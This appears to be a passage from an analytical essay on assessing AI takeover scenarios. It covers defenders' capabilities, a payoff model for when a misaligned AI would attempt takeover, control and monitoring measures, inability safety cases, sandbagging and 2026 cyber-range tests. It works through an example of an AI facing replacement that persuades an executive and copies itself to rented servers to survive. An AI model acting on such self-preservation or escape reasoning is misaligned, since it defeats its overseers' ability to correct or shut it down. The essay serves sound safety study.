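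Professional forecasters also made the mistake of judging a detailed story more likely than one part of it. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of them how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. The geometric mean of their estimates was 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations, and their mean was 0.47%. The second estimate was more than three times the first, although it also required relations to be suspended. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the suspension.

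A takeover story can affect readers in the same way. Suppose someone thinks that the chance of an AI takeover by any means is 1%, then reads a story about one and gives that story 3%. These estimates are inconsistent, because the story is only one of the ways a takeover could happen. The reader should raise the 1% if the story described a route they had overlooked, or lower the 3% if it was merely vivid. Judging the bare steps, without the names and dialogue, can help the reader decide which estimate to change. Tversky and Kahneman also found that people make the mistake much less often when they count cases, so it may help to ask in how many of a thousand similar worlds each step would happen.

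An author can reply that the story was only an existence proof, meant to refute the claim that such an AI could never cause a catastrophe. The story can do that even if its route to catastrophe is very unlikely to work. But the author can't also use it to argue that people should be very worried without estimating how likely the route is to work or showing that there are many others.

### Defenders who stand still

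In many takeover stories, the AI improves every month while everyone else stays the same. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, criticized *AI 2027* for this in an essay that Kokotajlo (2025), one of the scenario's authors, reposted with his replies as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. In the bleaker of the scenario's two endings, a misaligned AI kills nearly everyone in 2030 with engineered diseases. But the scenario also has people curing cancer and even ageing by 2029, and Buterin asks why people with such advanced medicine would be so easy to infect.

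Buterin estimates how much a few defences against airborne disease could do together. Cleaner indoor air might cut transmission fourfold, telling people at once that they are infected might cut it threefold, and modestly boosting their immune systems might cut it by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these reduce transmission 18-fold. If each patient would otherwise infect 15 people, each would then infect fewer than one on average, and the outbreak would die out. The scenario's AI covers fields with factories by 2030, so he thinks the second-best AI in that world could install air filters within a few years, even though that sounds unrealistic.

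Buterin makes similar arguments about hacking and persuasion. Developers could use very capable AI to find the flaws in their software before they release it, and people could have their own AI warn them when someone is manipulating them. He doesn't expect people to win such a conflict cleanly, but he argues that an already powerful AI might not attack at all if the attack had a good chance of partly failing.

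Kokotajlo agrees that a friendly AI at a rival company could foil any particular attack, but he expects no rival to have such an AI. The scenario didn't say what happened to the rivals, but he imagines that the leading companies absorb or crush most of them during 2028. He thinks defenders six months behind would probably lose. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader, but at least one of them would need an aligned AI, and he expects the extra work of aligning it to delay that company by more than three months.

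So Kokotajlo's defence of the story depends on an assumption the story left out, that nobody independent remains to build the defences. Readers can dispute this. Tom Davidson, a commenter, thought a six-month lag would be fine because both a takeover and the defences against it involve physical construction that takes years.

If people do depend on the leading AI for their defences, it could quietly neglect the ones that would work. Davidson suggested a test in which a company asks its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and asks human experts for 50 of their own. If the experts think of an excellent project that the AI missed, the company has some evidence that the AI is holding back. Kokotajlo doubted that this would settle the question. He compared the AI to a company that pays for many worthy projects but none that would limit its own power. Outsiders may find the omission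 suspicious, but they can't agree that it proves anything. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, replied that an AI company's staff would have far more influence over their AI than a few campaigners have over a company.

Past experience is mixed on whether defensive AI stays ahead. Yudkowsky asked why, if it does, nobody had built an AI to talk people out of chatbot-encouraged delusions before such delusions became a problem. The way OpenAI and Anthropic handled the weaknesses they found in encryption is a more hopeful example.

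Kokotajlo conceded that real events would probably be messier than the scenario, which was meant to be short. He could imagine a war instead of a single decisive attack. But he pointed out that a country could survive the first attack and still lose. Even if France had a power grid that no AI could hack, it would still face an army of robots built by the industries of the United States and China. He also challenged Buterin to write his own scenario, a few pages long, showing who builds the defences and when. That request is fair, because a story about successful defence can also leave out steps.

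Demski, who wrote the story about the prediction machine, thought Buterin's rebuttals missed the point because a superintelligence would probably find a better method than any people can think of. Perhaps it would, but then the details of the story don't support its conclusion, and readers have to judge the general claim about superintelligence separately. Demski's reply is also much weaker for a restricted AI. If the imagined AI is no more intelligent than people, then people should be able to think of most of its plans, and they would probably have equally good AIs of their own.

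### An AI with something to lose

An AI with the harmful aim that the method assumes might have a workable route to takeover and still not take it. In an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith explains why an AI's abilities affect whether it would try, even if its aims stay the same.

He gives the example of an employee who could hack into her company's payment system. She has an even chance of getting away with about $10 million, and would then have to live abroad under a false name. Whether she tries depends on how much she wants the money, how happy she is in her current job, how much she dislikes lying and stealing, and how bad it would be to get caught. An AI considering a takeover faces a similar choice.

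The choice can be written as a formula. Let *S* be the value of carrying on honestly, *W* the value of success after subtracting whatever she dislikes about the means, and *F* the value of failure. If success is better than honesty and honesty is better than failure, trying is worthwhile only when the chance of success is greater than

(*S* − *F*) / (*W* − *F*)

The table applies this to an AI, with invented values.

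| Situation | Cooperating (*S*) | Success (*W*) | Failure (*F*) | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60 | 100 | 0 | More than 60% |
| Cooperation pays better | 90 | 100 | 0 | More than 90% |
| Failure is much worse | 60 | 100 | −100 | More than 80% |
| The AI dislikes the means | 60 | 80 | 0 | More than 75% |
| Cooperation is worthless to the AI | 0 | 100 | 0 | Any chance at all |

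A superintelligence that is 99% sure of winning would attack in every row. Carlsmith thinks this is why people making the classic arguments could say so little about motives. If takeover is nearly certain to succeed, the AI can ignore what happens if it fails and needs only a slight preference for ruling the world. If it has many ways to win, it can also avoid any that it dislikes. But if a restriction reduced its chance of winning to 40%, it would cooperate in every row except the last, even with the same aims.

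This is a problem for a fortiori arguments, because handicapping the AI also makes it less likely to attempt an attack. An author who takes the attack from a story about a superintelligence and gives it to a weaker AI has to explain why the weaker AI would still take the risk.

Carlsmith's earlier essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), applies this to one of Bostrom's examples, in which an AI that has to make at least one paperclip takes over the world so that it can keep checking that the paperclip exists. This makes sense only if taking over the world requires giving up almost nothing. Carlsmith imagines a person who wants to make one paperclip and also to spend the week with their family. They would hardly leave home for a month of hacking and construction to become slightly surer about the paperclip. The state of the world after the takeover also matters. Someone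 might gladly accept a flourishing kingdom as a gift but not want it if they had to bomb it to ruins first.

One commenter on the 2024 essay expects such an AI to value cooperation at close to zero, because it would share almost none of people's values. The last row of the table shows this case, where any chance of winning is worth taking for the AI.

People might be able to make cooperation more valuable to the AI by offering it a deal. In the discussion of Buterin's essay, Davidson argued that people are well placed to do this because they have courts and contracts, while AIs plotting to break the law have little reason to trust one another's promises. Finnveden doubted people would offer enough. Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, thought a superintelligence would break any deal as soon as people were no longer useful to it. That worry is smaller for a restricted AI, which may need people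 for a long time.

Some restrictions make an attempt more likely. An AI that is locked in a box and due for replacement gains little by behaving well. If the value of cooperating falls from 60 to 10 in the first row, an escape is worth trying with only a 10% chance of success. The framework also assumes that the AI judges its chances fairly well. An AI that believes its chance is 70% when it is 5% would try and probably fail, and could do a lot of damage in the process.

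Carlsmith isn't reassured. He thinks people may be able to avoid a situation in which a single AI could easily take over. But he expects that, by default, whether people stay in charge will come to depend on how well they restrict AIs and on whether the AIs choose to seek power.

### Intelligence and power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that writers on superintelligence confuse intelligence with power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, but they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. A very intelligent AI would therefore be dangerous only if it also gained power. Many safety researchers assume it would and concentrate on giving it good aims, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor would rather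 stop it from gaining power.

Narayanan and Kapoor list ordinary engineering methods for controlling AI systems. Inspectors can audit a system before a company uses it, monitors can call in a person when it behaves oddly, and automatic cut-offs can stop it at a preset limit. Companies can also give each system only the access its job requires. Narayanan and Kapoor expect businesses to do much of this out of self-interest, because a poorly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes.

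They also think that takeover stories leave out the long period in which an AI has to earn people's trust. Suppose a robot's owner tells it to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it breaks traffic laws or steals the paperclips. Its makers would switch it off and redesign it long before anybody put a similar system in charge of a factory. An AI might behave well until it had enough power, but they regard such deception as an engineering problem and think better AI will also help people detect it.

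The essay became the most influential thing either of them had done, according to their *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. A critical 2026 essay, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suggests that the original is popular mainly because people want it to be true. Even if that is right, it doesn't show that the original's argument is wrong.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies to the argument itself. It accepts that intelligence is hard to define, but says size is too. People could argue about whether a long, thin snake is bigger than a person, but nobody doubts that a jumbo jet is. An AI could likewise be so much more intelligent than people that the definition would hardly matter.

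The reply also disputes the claim that people hand over power to AI slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that hospitals and courts still mostly make important decisions about people with simple, decades-old statistical methods. The AI Futures Project answers that one study found 76% of doctors already using ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions, mostly without their hospitals arranging it. If individuals can adopt AI on their own, the least careful users, rather than the most careful institutions, determine how fast it gains influence.

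The two sides also disagree about how far AI can surpass people. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. They think luck plays such a large part in these tasks that people are already close to the limit. The AI Futures Project sees no reason for the limit to be near human ability, and notes that human forecasting has improved a great deal since the 1980s.

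The 2026 trials in which AI did better than debaters and charity canvassers count against part of this prediction. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already said that such tests prove little, because participants don't have much to lose and people often give to charity willingly. The trials don't show that AI could persuade someone to do something that would ruin them.

The record on control is mixed too. The break-ins by OpenAI's agents show that people don't always decide how much power an AI has. But OpenAI could still switch the agents off, and it responded by tightening its restrictions, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

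Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk because further research might show that the true risk is zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth until better measurements settled the question. The AI Futures Project objects that being unsure whether something is dangerous is no reason to treat it as safe. In early 2020, people who waited for proof that the new coronavirus would spread around the world lost time they could have used to prepare.

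The two sides disagree less about restricted scenarios than their titles suggest. The AI Futures Project accepts that controls of this kind are valuable while AI is near the human level, and doubts only that AI will stay there. So anyone who writes a scenario in which an AI of ordinary human ability causes harm has to explain how it gets past controls that both sides expect to be useful. Military AI may be an exception, because Narayanan and Kapoor leave it out of their analysis, and a government that gives an AI weapons has itself given the AI the power to cause harm.

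### Checking a single step

These objections suggest some questions to ask about each step of a scenario:

1. Does the step use an ability that the author removed or never mentioned?
2. How likely is the bare step, and could something else serve the same purpose?
3. What will the defenders have by then, including AI of their own?
4. Would the AI do better to cooperate?
5. Who gives the AI this power, and can they take it back?

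Suppose an AI does the office work for a shipping company that plans to replace it next year. The AI wants to keep running. The author stipulates that it can't break into computers. In the third step of the story, it persuades the finance director to rent space in a data centre and moves a copy of itself there.

The persuasion is unremarkable, since the AI only has to write a good business case. But renting the space doesn't give the AI access to the new machines. If the company's technicians control them, the AI would have to break in, which the author has ruled out. The author could fix this by having the technicians give the AI an account to manage the machines for them.

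The director might well refuse. If the chance of a yes is 20%, the step looks weak on its own, but the AI could try again next quarter or suggest a cheaper service. Whether this director signs this contract doesn't matter much, because the story only requires that the AI get computers somehow.

The defenders include an auditor, and perhaps another AI that checks large contracts. The contract is real and the price is normal, so neither has much reason to object. Somebody who monitors what the machines are running is more likely to notice the copy, but the author hasn't said whether anybody monitors this.

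Asking for the contract risks very little. If the director says no, the company has only turned down a suggestion, and the AI can go on cooperating. Moving the copy is riskier, because the company may switch the AI off at once if anyone notices. But the company is going to replace the AI anyway, so the AI has less to lose than one with a secure future.

The step is weakest on the last question. The shipping company pays the rent and can cancel the contract, and its technicians can wipe the machines. The AI gains a second place to run, but its owners can still switch it off there. To continue the story, the author has to add a step in which the AI gets computers that the company doesn't control, and that step needs good answers to the same questions.

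## When the scenario finds no way to cause harm: is it reassurance?

Researchers who look for ways an AI could cause harm sometimes find none. The RAND team, for example, found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction through nuclear war. The more likely a search was to find a way if one existed, the more reassuring such a result is.

Suppose someone thinks there is an even chance that an AI without a body could do some particular harm, and a team looks for a way it could and finds none. If the team had a 90% chance of finding any way that existed, the chance that one exists falls from 50% to about 9%. If the team had only a 10% chance, it falls to about 47%, so the failed search gives almost no reassurance.

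### Options that nobody can list

The main reason to doubt a search that finds no way to cause harm is that the imagined AI may be better at searching than the people who did it. They can list what they would try themselves, but an AI that knew more law, chemistry or programming than any of them would have options that had never occurred to them, and they couldn't tell which ones were missing from their list. Gatekeepers in the AI-box game mistakenly took their own failure to think of a convincing argument as a sign that none existed.

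Defences that start from a list have the same weakness. If a bank's security team lists 20 ways to steal from the bank and blocks them all, a thief who knows another way can still use it, and the team can't tell from its own work that this other way exists.

Some defences work against methods nobody has thought of. Every theft from the bank's accounts has to end with money leaving them, so a delay on large transfers could stop a thief whose method the team never imagined. Such a defence is more reassuring than a long list of blocked methods, provided the team is right that every theft must end that way.

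An imagined AI no more intelligent than people is less likely to find a way to cause harm that the scenario's writers missed, but it still could. Security researchers regularly find software flaws that equally clever developers missed for years, because more people have spent more time looking. A million copies of an AI with ordinary human intelligence could find overlooked ways to cause harm for the same reason.

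### Losing at chess

Writers on AI often use chess to illustrate why someone might be confident that an AI would defeat humanity without being able to say how. A beginner who plays a grandmaster can be almost certain of losing, even though she can't predict the grandmaster's moves. If she could predict them all, she could play that well herself.

Chess players have good grounds for such predictions. The Elo rating system gives each player a number that reflects their past results. If the stronger player's rating is *d* points higher, the weaker player's expected score per game, with a draw counting as half, is

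1 / (1 + 10<sup>*d*/400</sup>)

Under the Elo formula, a gap of 400 points gives the weaker player an expected score of about 9%, and a gap of 800 points about 1%. The formula works without any information about the moves because people have played millions of rated games under the same rules, and both players are known to want to win. Nobody has a record of contests between humanity and hostile AIs from which to calculate a rating.

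Chess also shows that skill can't overcome every handicap. A grandmaster who starts without a queen will still beat a beginner but will probably lose to another grandmaster. A grandmaster with only a king can't beat anyone, because a lone king can't give checkmate. Anyone who knows the rules can prove this without guessing what the grandmaster might think of. An author who takes abilities away from an AI needs to know whether it has lost the equivalent of a queen or of everything but the king, but the real world has no short rulebook that would settle this.

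In the supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Yudkowsky and Soares claim more broadly that an outcome is an "easy call" when almost all pathways lead to it. They think that ten or a hundred stories would be more convincing than the one about Sable, and suggest three other beginnings. AI could suddenly get much better at learning over the long term, or progress could stall for years until somebody finds a better algorithm. Progress could also be slow and mostly harmless until one day AIs become able to cut people out of decisions if they work together.

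A hundred such stories would show that disaster could happen in many ways, but not that most possible futures end in disaster, since an optimist could write a hundred stories with happy endings. An outcome is predictable when some cause pushes towards it on every path. For example, nobody can forecast a raindrop's path down a hillside, but gravity explains why it ends up in the valley.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that their case rests on the general arguments in the first part of the book rather than on the story. They invite sceptics to write their own detailed stories, and say that the hopeful ones tend to make AI unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically powerless. The complaint about powerlessness has less force against a restricted scenario, because its author limits the AI's power on purpose, though the author can still misjudge how much power is left.

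### A circuit that turned into a radio

A blind search has found a channel that the researchers hadn't considered. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes Layzell's attempt to produce an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate. He wanted it to oscillate 25,000 times a second without the capacitor that engineers normally use to set the timing. He had a computer connect ten transistors in various ways, measure how well each circuit worked, and make new circuits by varying and combining the best. In 10 of 20 runs, this produced a working oscillator.

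Some of the other circuits scored well without oscillating steadily. They had become radio receivers that amplified signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. Each measurement lasted only two-thousandths of a second, and the signals were steady enough over that time to earn a good score. Metal tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial, though nobody had given the circuits one.

Other circuits relied on equally unexpected things. Some stopped working if somebody unplugged the oscilloscope Layzell was using to measure them, because current had been flowing through it. Others stopped when somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. In many of the circuits that didn't oscillate, the output voltage rose when a person's hand came close.

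Bird and Layzell argue that this could hardly have happened in a simulation, because experimenters simulate only the parts of the surroundings they think are relevant. Thought experiments have the same limit. If an author imagines a sealed computer and doesn't think of radio noise, the imagined AI will never use it.

The case is weaker evidence about escape. Layzell's program tried many circuits and got a score for each, whereas an AI in a sealed box might get few attempts and no feedback. The radios only received signals and did not control the computers that sent them. The evolved circuits were also fragile. Replacing an oscillator's transistors with supposedly identical ones could change its frequency by 30%. We can't safely assume that a real machine has no unlisted channels, but many such channels may be useless to an AI trying to escape.

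### "It would think of something"

Critics object that the argument from unknown routes can be used to dismiss any finding that an AI couldn't cause harm. If they show that an AI couldn't hire helpers, defenders reply that it would break into computers. If they show that it couldn't do that either, defenders reply that it would think of something. The same reply could be made about an AI on a computer with no electricity. Critics conclude that because the argument fits every possible result, it gives no reason to expect one result over another.

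Physics and the amount of computing a task requires do limit what an AI can do. Suppose an AI tries to read a message encrypted with a 128-bit key, which has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. Even if it controlled all the AI chips in the world at the start of 2026, and each of their combined 3 × 10²² calculations per second tested one key, trying every key would take about 360 million years, however intelligent the AI was.

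But this limit applies to only one method. The AI could look for a mathematical shortcut, break into the recipient's computer or pay somebody for a copy. A physical limit is much more reassuring when it applies to something that every method needs. CATE, for example, needed something like a server farm to think at all, whatever method it came up with.

People's guesses about what intelligence can't do are less reliable than physics, as the early doubts about protein folding showed.

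To make the claim testable, its defenders have to say in advance what the AI can do, how long it has, what defences it faces and which result would count against them. For example, the prediction "An AI this capable will get through this network within two days" could turn out to be false.

Researchers could also test whether people fail to foresee what a more capable attacker would do. Security experts could list every way they can think of to break into a network, and seal the list before a more capable AI attacks. If the list included nearly all of the AI's methods, unknown routes would be less of a worry than they seem, but if it missed most of them, people should put little trust in such lists. Repeating the test with several models would show whether the share of missing methods rises with the AI's ability, though the trend might not continue far beyond the models tested.

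The searchers can be tested too. If an engineer hides ten flaws in a system and the team finds six, its success rate for flaws of that kind is about 60%. If there was a 50% chance that another system had such a flaw, a failed search by this team would lower it to about 29%. The team would probably do worse with unfamiliar kinds of flaw, which matter most here.

### Restrictions that contradict themselves

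A restricted scenario can also give false reassurance because the AI it describes couldn't exist. Suppose a scenario includes an AI that predicts people's reactions extremely well but can't manipulate anyone. If it can predict how an engineer would react to any message, it can draft a thousand messages, predict her reaction to each, and send the one most likely to get her to act in a way that serves its goal. An AI that can predict reactions this well can therefore manipulate people, so the scenario contradicts itself.

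The author can fix the scenario by removing something else. The AI might have no way to send messages, too little computing power to compare a thousand drafts, or no inclination to use its predictions this way. Each restriction leaves different ways to cause harm. For example, an AI that can't send messages could still influence people if its owners used its predictions to write their own messages.

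Predicting people and changing their minds are somewhat different abilities, though. Someone may know a friend well enough to be sure that nothing will talk him out of a bad marriage. In the political persuasion trials, personal information about the participants made the AI models barely more persuasive. Understanding a person helps an AI persuade them only if some message would work and the AI can find it.

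Other abilities tend to appear together even though one could logically exist without the other. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports the UK AI Security Institute's view that skill at cyberattacks increasingly emerges as a by-product of better programming and greater autonomy. A scenario can include a superb programmer that can't hack, but developers might find such an AI hard to build.

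Developers can withhold some abilities from an AI while keeping others by leaving material out of its training data. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that this was an effective and selective safeguard in openly available protein models, but that it might not survive further training. Anyone who downloads such a model might therefore be able to restore the missing ability.

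### Arguments that a system can't do harm

Companies and governments use similar reasoning to decide whether real AI systems are safe. They can present this reasoning in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the British nuclear industry was the first to use safety cases formally, in 1965.

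An inability argument is one kind of safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes it as the claim that a system isn't capable enough to cause serious harm even if it attempts to. It has three parts:

1. The harm requires certain capabilities.
2. Tests show that the system lacks them.
3. Therefore the system can't cause the harm.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) contrasts the inability argument with two others. A control argument relies on safeguards to stop the system from doing harm, and a trustworthiness argument relies on the system behaving well even though it could do harm. An inability argument is simpler because it relies on neither.

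Goemans and colleagues give a hacking example. The developer starts with the easiest ways an AI could help an attacker, since an AI that fails at these is unlikely to manage harder ones. For instance, an AI might help someone with no technical training attack essential services as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice could. The developer then chooses tasks that stand in for the skills involved, such as security puzzles, and tests whether the AI brings a novice up to the apprentice's level. If it doesn't, the developer can argue that this danger is acceptably low.

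A scenario that finds no way to cause harm covers only attacks that somebody has thought of. Goemans and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to foresee new kinds of attack, so they propose watching for them after release and revising the safety case if any appear. That is sensible, but it doesn't show that the AI can't carry out such an attack.

Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, list four assumptions behind inability arguments that rely on tests:

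- The list of dangerous capabilities is complete.
- The tests cover everything on the list.
- The tests are realistic enough to predict what the AI could do in use.
- The tests bring out nearly the best that the AI can do.

They write that there is no agreed procedure for making sure the first assumption holds. The last assumption fails if testers give the AI poor tools or too little computing time, or if the AI deliberately does badly, which researchers call "sandbagging".

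Chance can mislead testers too. A model that succeeds in 20% of attempts has about an 11% chance of failing ten times in a row. A tester who saw only those ten failures might conclude that the model can't do the task, but an attacker who ran it ten more times would have about an 89% chance of at least one success.

An inability argument also depends on where people use the AI. A model that can't break into a hospital's network may be unable to alter patients' records from outside, but the hospital might give it an account to update them. Goemans and colleagues point out that a developer can't take back a model that anyone can download, so the developer has to look further ahead in its safety case. Balesni and colleagues add that a missing affordance becomes less reassuring as AI grows more autonomous, because the AI could obtain the affordance without its owners intending it to.

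### Companies' capability thresholds

AI companies have built this reasoning into their safety policies by naming capabilities that require stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and one with "Critical" capability could introduce new ones. OpenAI may not release a High model until safeguards have reduced the risk enough, and a Critical model needs safeguards even during development.

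A model counts as Critical for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended, important systems without human help. It also counts if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. In 2026 OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that its Astra model had reached this level. OODA Loop reported that OpenAI later concluded Astra had, making it the first model in the category.

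At the first announcement, OpenAI already couldn't rule out the ability, so it could no longer argue that the model was safe because it lacked that ability. It then had to depend more on safeguards. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests where people tried to trick it into forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Because Astra didn't refuse the other 8.5%, OpenAI also monitors users.

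Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, has a threshold for misaligned AI that depends on both a system's abilities and how it is used. The threshold covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate ability to pursue goals and deceive. As long as serious sabotage by such a system is only plausible, the argument for safety may "rely heavily on capability limitations". As the risk becomes harder to rule out, Anthropic expects developers to add restrictions, monitoring and evidence about the AI's tendency to deceive. It also warns that once AI does much of the research behind a safety assessment, the AI could manipulate the evidence.

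Thresholds are less clear in practice than in theory. In February, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" around biological risks. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. Laboratory trials gave better evidence, but their results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time the trials finished.

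### The network tests of 2026

AISI's tests of hacking ability show how quickly a finding that AI models can't do something can become outdated. The institute builds simulated company networks and has AI models attack them. In the first, The Last Ones, a model must complete 32 steps to steal data from a protected internal database, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). AISI estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours. The second network, Cooling Tower, includes the kind of systems that run industrial equipment. The third, Zero Energy, imitates a company that does sensitive research and has much stronger security.

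| Reported in 2026 | Model | Network | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | None |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
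| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

(An unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra.)

Mythos Preview's failure at Cooling Tower was poor evidence that it couldn't attack industrial systems. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* explains that the model got stuck in the office part of the network, so the test hardly measured its skill with industrial equipment. About a month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model had solved the whole network, so the earlier finding went out of date without the release of a new model.

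Neither of these networks had people or software actively defending it, and AISI wrote in April that it couldn't say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. Zero Energy, a network AISI built with the American security company SpecterOps, was a step towards finding out. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review its design, and nobody planted a way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the network took five months to prepare and that the models solved it the first time AISI used it.

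The attacks were also cheap. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives medians of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen in its earlier networks.

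This is the closest thing so far to a real test of the argument from unknown routes. Specialists built and checked a network without planting a route through it and expected no model to get through, but two did. The test would have been better if the specialists had first made a sealed list of the routes they could think of, because it would show how many of the models' methods they had not foreseen.

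The specialists also misconfigured the router, which let the models reach internal systems without first breaking in from outside. The mistake makes the result weaker evidence of the models' hacking skill, but it is another example of a route the designers didn't know about.

Several other conditions made the attack easier than it would be against many real companies:

- AISI had disabled the safeguards that normally stop the models from helping with attacks.
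- Automatic protection software was running, but no person or AI responded to its alarms.
- Some of Windows' security features were off because they didn't work well in the simulation.
- The computers lacked the latest security updates.

The network was also small and had no real users or cloud services, unlike most companies' networks. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the internet was off during the test. AISI therefore didn't measure whether the models could get in from outside, avoid a skilled security team or help a human attacker. Because AISI told the models to attack, it also didn't test whether they would do so unasked.

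In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the NCSC says the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a test on real software and hardware in which GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the "Elite" ones. A developer could still use that failure to argue that GPT-6 Astra can't cause harms that require the skills tested by the "Elite" challenges, but the argument would need checking again with every new version.

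A finding of no harm would also need to be checked again whenever testers allow more computing. In the tests it uses to track progress over time, AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra at Zero Energy used 73.1 million, about 29 times as many. AISI calls the December results "a floor, not a ceiling", since better tools, larger budgets or human guidance could improve them. However, cheating can make a model look more skilled than it is, and AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all its hacking tests.

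Even a correct finding about what attackers can't do may soon be out of date. Haigh expects models that anyone can download to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027, because they are about four to six months behind the leading ones. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute estimated the gap at six to ten months. Haigh advises organisations to treat any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as probably outdated.
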